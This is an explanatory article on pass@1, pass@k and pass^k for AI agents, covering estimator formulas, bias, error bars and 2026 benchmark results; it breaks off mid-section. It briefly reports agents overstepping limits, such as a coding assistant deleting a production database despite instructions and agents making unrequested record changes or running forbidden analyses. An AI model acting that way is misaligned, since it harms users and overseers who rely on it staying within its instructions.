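# Pass@k and pass@1: what AI agents can do once, what they can do reliably, and what the difference means for risk

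## Measuring an agent by repeated attempts

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k measure how often an AI agent succeeds at a task over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass-hat-k") is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers need more than one measure because agents are inconsistent. The same agent, given the same instructions and files, may fix a software fault on one attempt and make it worse on the next. Developers use these numbers to decide whether an agent is ready for customers. They also matter for safety, because some kinds of harm would require only one success among many failures, while others would require reliable work over a long period.

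### Agents and how benchmarks score them

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. An LLM agent combines a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. On each pass, the model receives the record of everything so far and writes a response, often some reasoning followed by a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of time or steps.

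A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic points out in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can make a large difference. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Mistral's Devstral-2 model on 500 programming tasks with two scaffolds. The model solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

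A benchmark is a collection of tasks together with a verifier, which tells successful attempts from failed ones. The verifier can be a program, another model or a human judge. In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used, each task is a real issue from a public Python project. The agent edits the code, and the attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass. A good verifier checks the outcome itself rather than the agent's report of it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the verifier should check whether the reservation is in the database.

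The starting state is also part of the task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the tools and initial files among an agent's inputs, along with the written instructions. If the instructions omit a file path that the verifier assumes, a failed attempt is evidence of a flaw in the task, not in the agent.

### Why attempts differ

In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, the same models attempted the same expense-reimbursement task more than once. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

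The most obvious reason an agent's attempts differ is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, including the model's own output, so a different word early on changes the probabilities for everything that follows.

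Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and every attempt should in principle come out the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order depends on how many requests a server is processing together, so other people's requests can alter the last digits of a model's calculations and occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked.

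The laboratory's engineers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that numbers were always added in the same order, all 1,000 texts matched, but the model ran more slowly.

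The difference is harmless in a paragraph about Feynman, but an agent acts on what it writes, so a few words may decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks and describe two of them in detail, both by the same Qwen model at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to Paginator, a component of the Django web framework. The two texts match for 93 tokens, then one continues with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first attempt searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

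On the tool-use tasks studied in *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), failure looks more like gradual drift than the result of an early fork. Lee took 22 models' attempts at 108 tasks, with three attempts per model and task, and compared successes with failures by the same model on the same task. The comparison measured how closely each attempt kept to the set of tools that most successful attempts used. Lee found no detectable difference between successful and failed attempts through the first half of the work, and a gap appeared only at the three-quarter mark. A call to a tool outside the set also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it. The measure is coarse, however, because it registers which tools an agent calls but not how the agent uses them. The two Django attempts both opened with a search command, so this measure would not have distinguished them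 at the point where they diverged.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that held the model, scaffold and tasks constant and varied only the computing resources. Under the strictest limits, where a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt, the rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8%. Without limits, the rate was 0.5% and the agent scored 6 points higher, partly because it could try approaches that need a lot of memory. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, without measuring it formally, that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy.

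### Counting the successes

All three measures rest on the per-task success rate, the probability p that an agent succeeds on one particular task. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. In three independent attempts, it fails every time with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so pass@3 is 97.3%. It succeeds every time with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so pass^3 is 34.3%. An airline that saw only one of these figures could misjudge the agent.

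Pass@1, at 70%, lies between them. Developers often publish only this number, but because it is an average, it does not by itself show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50% on a benchmark of ten tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks and never solves the other five, while the second has an even chance on each of the ten. A user could learn which five tasks to give the first agent, but could not rely on the second for any of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy scores in general in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

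The remedy is to repeat the attempts, but according to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent only once per task and report the share of successes as pass@1. When Bjarnason's team ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that the same kind of variation had already made reported improvements hard to interpret in reinforcement learning, where systems are trained by trial and error.

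Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. In Lee's data, 12.5% of model-task pairs succeeded on all three attempts, 65% failed on all three, and 22.5% had mixed results. Three attempts probably understate the size of the mixed group, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing all three and looking as if it cannot do the task.

### Where the measures came from

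Pass@k grew out of program synthesis, where checking an answer is often far easier than producing one. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into working C++. The system could compile and test one candidate program after another, and they reported its "success rate at B", the share of problems it solved within B tries. It solved 44.7% with 100 tries and roughly a quarter with its first guess alone.

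The measure took its current form in Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced its Codex model. Codex wrote a short Python function from a description and then stopped, so it was not an agent. The team wrote 164 problems of this kind, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and when it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of them.

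Pass@k suited this setting because the unit tests could identify a correct sample among the hundred without human help, and the other 99 did no damage in the sealed environment where the team ran them. Variation between samples also helped, because a more varied batch is more likely to contain a correct program. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

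Chen and colleagues also noted that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the tests and chooses the best sample. A programmer who uses the model as autocomplete has no such tests and wants one suggestion. For that case, the team tried picking the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. With a further-trained version of Codex, one sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Generating 100 samples raised this to 44.5% when the team picked by probability and 77.5% when they picked by unit test, so most of the gain from repetition depended on having the tests.

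Customer service offers much less room for second tries. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on changing flight bookings and handling shop orders in conversation with a customer simulated by another language model. The agent has to follow the company's written policy, and the verifier compares the final database with the correct one. In each repetition, the simulated customer describes the same problem in different words.

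A real customer gets one attempt. Nobody chooses the best of eight conversations, and a mistaken refund has already gone out by the time anyone notices it. A company that uses a customer-service agent wants to know whether it will handle the same request correctly for each new customer. Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which builds such agents, introduced pass^k to measure this. Sierra's benchmark announcement, *τ-Bench*, explains pass^8 as the chance that an agent resolves all eight cases of the same issue with different customers.

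### Potential and reliable capability

Pass@k measures an agent's potential capability, which is what it achieves at least once when it gets many attempts. Pass^k is the better guide to its reliable capability, which is what it achieves on nearly every attempt. Other papers make the same distinction in different terms; *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), for instance, separates "any-run" from "every-run" accuracy.

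There is no natural cutoff for saying that an agent can do a task, or that it can do so reliably. One of the example problems in the Codex paper had a success rate of 0.005 per sample. A hundred samples would give about a 39% chance of at least one correct program, and a thousand would give more than 99%, so whether Codex "can" solve the problem depends on how many samples someone is willing to generate and whether they have a way to recognise a correct one. Even at another problem's success rate of 0.9, ten attempts in a row would all succeed only about 35% of the time.

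Reliability in the everyday sense also covers more than pass^k measures. Rabanser and colleagues include how well an agent handles changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Pass^k would count that as one failed attempt, the same as a formatting error.

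Which measure a company should consult when choosing a product depends largely on how it plans to use the product. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that assistants such as coding copilots get a "discount" on reliability because a person reviews their output, while unattended agents do not.

It is harder to say whether pass@k or pass@1 is the better measure of how dangerous an agent is. El Filali and Bedar quote a definition of evaluations as tests that provide "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". Such tests should detect the first rare success, which is a reason to use pass@k. Someone looking for a single exploitable flaw in a program could discard 99 failed attempts and keep the hundredth. But an agent running a long operation without help, where one mistake might expose it, would get only one attempt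 at many of the steps, so a high pass@100 on each step would be of little use to it.

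## The arithmetic of the gap

An evaluator cannot directly observe p, an agent's success rate on a task, so they have to run the agent n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k and pass^k from n and c. Interpreting results across a whole benchmark takes more care, because the same average success rate can occur with a very large gap between pass@k and pass^k or with no gap.

### Estimating from a count of successes

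Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and three succeed. The estimate of pass@5 is the share of all possible sets of five attempts that include at least one success. There are C(10, 5) = 252 sets of five, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Seven attempts failed, so C(7, 5) = 21 of those sets contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The estimate of pass^2 is the share of pairs in which both attempts succeeded, which is C(3, 2) = 3 out of C(10, 2) = 45, or 6.7%.

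The general formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues provided the formula for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues provided its counterpart for pass^k. Both are unbiased, meaning that the estimates would average to the true value if an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. Any k attempts picked without regard to their outcomes are k independent attempts at the task, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all succeed with probability p^k. The formulas average over every possible set of k attempts.

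An evaluator could also make exactly k attempts and record whether any succeeded, as Kulal and colleagues did. That method is unbiased too, but each task scores either 0 or 1, so the result varies more from one evaluation to the next. Chen's team made 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Treating c/n as if it were p makes the estimate of pass@k too low and that of pass^k too high, on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 83.2% for pass@5 and 0.3^2 = 9% for pass^2. This is equivalent to drawing attempts from the pool and putting each one back, so the same attempt can come up twice. Pass@k falls because a repeated failure uses up a chance to find a success, and pass^k rises because a single success drawn twice counts as repeated success.

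The bias is easiest to see with two attempts at a task where p is 0.5. The agent succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The true pass^2 is 25%. The shortcut gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, averaging 37.5%, while the unbiased formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, averaging 25%. For pass@2, the true value is 75%, but the shortcut averages 62.5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) attributes the upward bias in pass^k to the upward bend of the p^k curve, which means that an overestimate of p adds more to the result than an equally large underestimate subtracts.

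The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that a little remained for pass@k even when n was more than five times k. If two laboratories tested the same model, the one that made more attempts would therefore tend to report a higher score and seem to have the better model.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one evaluation. With ten attempts and a true p of 0.3, the exact formulas that Milletarì and Kundu derive give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 21 percentage points for pass@5 and 9 points for pass^2. Rare successes are easy to miss. In 200 attempts at the Codex problem with a success rate of 0.005, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and the estimate of pass@100 would then be zero when the true value is 39%.

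Both formulas also assume that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying the pass@k formula to a single program, with n as the number of test cases and c as the number that the program passes. A program that passes three of its ten tests is one failed attempt. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), one run of a search method produces a batch of candidate programs. These candidates are not independent, which may slightly bias the pass@k figures.

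### What an average hides

For a benchmark, the evaluator applies the formulas to each task and then averages the results. Averaging first and then raising the average to the power k generally gives the wrong answer.

The two agents described earlier both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks, and agent B has an even chance on every task. Five more attempts per task don't change agent A's results, so its pass@6 and pass^6 are both 50%. Agent B has a 1.6% chance (0.5^6) of failing all six attempts, so its pass@6 is 98.4%. It has the same chance of succeeding on all six, so its pass^6 is 1.6%.

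These agents are the extreme cases. Any agent with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass@6 between 50% and 98.4% and a pass^6 between 1.6% and 50%, depending on how its success rate varies from task to task. Real agents fall between the extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@5 of 52.9% for a coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, whereas an agent with a 34.4% chance of success on every task would have reached 87.9%.

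METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from an organisation that tests AI agents, describes the mixture for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. People often ask whether a 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each. METR cites the GPT-5 results to explain that the truth is in between.

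METR does not give the success rates within the mixed third. As an illustration, if p were 0.5 for every task in it, GPT-5's pass@6 would be 1/3 + (1/3 × 98.4%), or about 66%, and its pass^6 would be 1/3 + (1/3 × 1.6%), or about 34%.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@6 | pass^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always solves the same half) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B (even chance on every task) | 50% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
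| GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, assuming p = 0.5 for the mixed third | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The result does not depend heavily on the assumption. If the success rates in the mixed third were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass@6 would be about 62% and pass^6 about 38%. The boundaries between the thirds are less certain. METR normally makes six attempts per task, and an agent with a success rate of 0.9 has a 53% chance of succeeding all six times. With more attempts, GPT-5 would probably fail at some of the tasks it "always" solved and succeed at some it "never" solved.

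### How pass@k grows with more attempts

On a single task, pass@k rises quickly with k. Each attempt multiplies the chance of having no success by 1 − p, so an agent with p = 0.5 has less than one chance in a thousand of failing ten times in a row. Across a benchmark, the agent solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so any further increase in pass@k has to come from the hard ones.

An agent with a lower pass@1 can therefore overtake one with a higher pass@1 when both get more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* illustrates this with two hypothetical sets of success rates on three problems. The first set is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a pass@1 of 53%. The second is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, which gives a pass@1 of 13%. With 20 attempts at each problem, the first set reaches only 67%, because one problem remains almost impossible, while the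 second reaches 84%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this growth over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. The 57% probably overstates the model's ability, because the researchers checked only the final answer, so lucky guesses counted as successes. They also tested an agent, a DeepSeek model with tools for editing code, on real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

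Many of the curves that Brown and colleagues plotted roughly follow a formula with two constants, a and b, which differ between models and benchmarks:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same factor. If b is 0.3, that factor is about two, so an agent with 10% of its tasks unsolved after 100 attempts would have about 5% unsolved after 1,000 and 2.5% after 10,000. The formula did not fit one of the Llama models on formal mathematical proofs, or the Pythia models on programming problems, none of which they solved even in 10,000 attempts.

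In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern puzzling, because on each individual task the chance of no success falls exponentially with repeated attempts, much faster than a power law. They confirmed this on 128 of the mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that another team had used to test jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce material it would normally refuse to produce. The average over tasks still followed a power law for most of the models.

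Their explanation is that benchmarks contain many tasks with very low success rates. After k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks whose success rate p is well above 1/k, but probably not those with p well below it. The share still unsolved therefore depends on how many tasks have a success rate under about 1/k. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally common, pass@k is exactly k/(k + 1), so 9 attempts solve 90% of tasks and 99 attempts solve 99%. If more tasks have success rates near zero, pass@k grows more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pass@k follows a power law with exponent b for large k if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

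The theorem also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, against which jailbreaks succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every harmful request succeeded within the available number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the growth in the success rate.

Since the distribution of success rates determines the curve, an evaluator can use it to forecast pass@k at values of k too large to test. With 100 attempts per task, the evaluator can't distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, but can count the tasks that had no successes and fit a distribution that puts the right number of tasks near zero. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. The forecast still depends on the shape the evaluator assumes for the part of the distribution too close to zero to measure. Some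 tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, one Llama model could not reach 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because the answer key contained an error.

A forecast of this kind applies only to the current model, because further training changes the success rates themselves. Researchers disagree about how it changes them. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training". For example, a model with a pass@100 of 60% might have a pass@1 well above or well below 60% after further training.

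### How many attempts, and how many tasks

More attempts make a benchmark score more precise, but only up to a point. Take a benchmark of M tasks with n attempts at each, and treat the tasks as a random sample from some wider class of work. The variance of the measured pass@1, which is the square of its standard error, is then:

variance = V/M + W/(M × n)

V is the variance of p across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome of a single attempt varies by chance. Adding attempts per task reduces only the term with W, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

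*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the case in which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally common, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of tasks halves it. Four attempts per task also halve it, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

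A common mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat each one as independent evidence. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with a measured pass@1 of 48%. Pooling the 400 attempts gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, almost three times as large, because the agent faced only 20 different tasks. With more attempts at the same tasks, the pooled error shrinks towards zero while the correct one levels off. Tasks can also be related to each other, for example when a benchmark asks several questions about the same passage. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error.

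How much data an evaluator needs therefore depends on the question. To compare two agents on one fixed benchmark, an evaluator only needs to repeat the runs, because the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would need to run each agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified about 9 times to detect a difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 times to detect 1 point, given a typical amount of variation. These figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference.

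To show that an agent is better at a whole class of work, the evaluator needs many tasks. Miller calculates how many it would take to detect a 3-point difference between two models, with the same risks of error and no chance variation between attempts. The published answer is 969, so Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. However, the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models, when the stated assumptions give 1/12. The correct answer is about 730. Many agent benchmarks are smaller than that. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and τ-bench, from Yao and colleagues, has 165.

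Comparing two agents task by task removes much of the noise from task difficulty, because the same tasks are usually hard for both. It can also reveal changes that an average would hide. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) counts the tasks that an agent solves on every attempt before and after a change to its set-up. Suppose that 30 tasks join this group and 10 leave it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, divides the square of the difference by the total, which gives (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. A second test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also counts a task that goes from one success in three attempts to two.

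Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a shortcut to reducing the noise. If a model always chooses its most likely answer, a true-or-false question that it used to answer correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question with a 40% success rate becomes one it always gets wrong. This removes the variation between attempts but, in Miller's example, triples the variation between tasks. It would also turn something like agent B into something like agent A, erasing the gap between pass@k and pass^k that repeated attempts are meant to measure.

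Very high and very low success rates take the most attempts to establish. An agent with a success rate of 0.99 on a task will succeed 299 times in a row about 5% of the time, so an evaluator would need roughly 300 straight successes to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 0.99. METR gives related reasons for not publishing time horizons at 99% reliability. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

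By the same arithmetic, 299 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that an agent's success rate is below 0.01. At a rate just under 0.01, the agent would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred attempts.

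## How large the gap is in current agents

In 2026, several research teams ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks, and all found potential capability well above reliable capability. The gap varies so much between models that pass@1 predicts it poorly. In the largest study, two models with almost the same pass@1 differed more than threefold in the share of tasks they solved on every attempt.

### Office requests with twenty attempts each

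*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace with 507 tasks from five fictional organisations, including a hotel chain, a car insurer and an online bank. Each task opens with a request from a customer or employee, played by another language model that gives further details only when the agent asks. The agent looks up records, applies the organisation's policy and changes the database. Each task has one correct final state, and an attempt fails if the agent omits a required change or makes an extra one. On 30 tasks, the verifier also checks what the agent told the user. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts per model.

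The table lists the seven models with the highest pass@1. The last column is the share of tasks on which a model both succeeded and failed at least once.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Solved 20 times out of 20 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% | 70.6% |
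| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 81.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download, both have a pass@1 a little under 60%. Over 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% every time. Astra solved 71.0% at least once and 45.6% every time. Astra resembles agent A from the previous section, which always solved the same half of its tasks, while Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B, which had an even chance on each.

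The models' ranking therefore depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes first on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20. Astra is fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20, behind Qwen3.6-27B, a much weaker model with a pass@1 of 33%. Astra's fifth place is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval for pass@1 overlaps with those of the other models ranked second to sixth, but its lead over GPT-5.4 on pass^20 is well outside the margin of error.

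The published pass^20 figures are slightly too high for most models. Li and colleagues used the shortcut described earlier, raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which biases the estimate upward. For example, a task with 19 successes and one failure counts as 0.36 of a solved task. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model solved every time. That lowers Kimi-K3's pass^20 from 17.6% to 13.4% and GPT-5.4's from 30.6% to 25.2%. The published figure for Opus 5 already equals this share, 241 of 507 tasks, so the table seems to mix the two methods. Li and colleagues preferred the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with a single failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

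The person making the request would have had trouble noticing many of the failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 43%, it left behind changes that the task did not call for. On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved an error message or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for write access. The policy required the agent to treat this as a new access request. Instead, it tried to grant the access directly, and the system refused because the employee already had access.

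Some of the inconsistency comes from the set-up. System errors count as failed attempts, and the simulated user sometimes makes mistakes. Two AI judges checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported claims or contradictions, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. The share flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another, so these errors may have lowered some agents' scores more than others'.

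### Coding and desktop work

The gap is also large in coding. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a large codebase, writing new tests, or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Scores were two to three times as high on pass@3 as on pass^3.

GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold (not the 2021 model of the same name), did best, with a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. If each attempt had had a 43.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would have been only 8%. Instead, about two thirds of its successful attempts were on tasks it solved all three times. As in Thinkingbox, models with similar averages could differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had pass@1 scores of 34.9% and 31.6%, but pass^3 scores of 22.9% and 14.4%.

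A verifier that grades the same answer differently each time could make a consistent agent look unreliable. In *SWE Atlas*, a language model grades part of the work against a checklist, and an attempt fails if it misses any essential item. When Raghavendra and colleagues had the model grade 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. Since an answer to a codebase question has about ten items, inconsistent verdicts on the other 0.8% could change the result for up to about 8% of answers.

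Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. An agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, so it solved roughly 36% of the tasks in all ten attempts, 42% in some but not all, and 22% in none.

The team then looked for the source of the inconsistency, using three attempts per task. Randomness in the choice of tokens explained only part of it. They set the temperature to 0 and made the calculations independent of other people's requests, the remedy that the Thinking Machines engineers had tested on text. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. With the models'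 own randomness removed, the remaining differences presumably came from the desktop, such as in how quickly a window opened.

Cosmetic changes to the desktop also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3, from 61.2% when all three attempts used the same desktop to 55.7% when two of them used altered versions. GPT-5's score fell by a statistically insignificant amount, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

Unclear instructions accounted for a larger share of the gap. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the verifier would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They based the rewrites on the verifier's code, which a real user would not have, so the rewriting is more useful for explaining the failures than for preventing them. It suggests that some of GPT-5's inconsistent results came from choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request when the verifier accepted only one.

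### Failing on every attempt

A small gap between pass@k and pass^k can also mean that an agent makes the same mistake each time. In one *SWE Atlas* task, the agent had to replace two old functions with a new one that stores its result and returns the stored copy when called again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the old functions in place and wrote a new one that redid the work on every call. It failed the same hidden test on all three attempts.

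The main pattern in *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is repeated failure. Its 97 tasks imitate industrial quality-control projects, in which an analyst works through a series of statistical checks. Some checks determine what the analyst may do next. For instance, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, any analysis of its measurements is worthless, and the analyst should stop or take another route. On 48 of the tasks, all the checks pass and the agent should carry on to the end. The other 49 require it to stop or change course.

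The 13 models had three attempts at each task. Their pass@3 scores ranged from 23% to 37%, so even the best model failed 63% of the tasks on all three attempts. Pass^3 ranged from 10% to 29%. On the 18 tasks that required a change of route, 11 of the 13 models had a pass^3 of zero, and the best model solved two tasks on all three attempts.

The agents could usually do the statistics. They made the right decision 92% of the time when the evidence supported continuing, but 19% of the time at the same points in the work when the data called for stopping or rerouting. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded that a check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

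A model that fails a task in three out of three attempts may still be able to do it with slightly different instructions. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping for a good reason would count as finishing, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or reroute rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models improved less or not at all, and none of them reached 50%. More attempts with the original instructions would probably not have revealed what Astra could do with the new ones.

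The automatic scoring is also strict, counting a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts who reviewed a sample of the reports judged that the agents handled 50% of the stopping and rerouting decisions acceptably, compared with 17% under the automatic scoring.

The same caution applies to Thinkingbox, where Astra failed all 20 attempts at 147 of the 507 tasks and GPT-5.4 failed all 20 at 45. Each task has a single correct outcome, so an agent that reads a policy differently from the people who wrote the task could fail every time. The counts do not separate such disagreements from a lack of ability.

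### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

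The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

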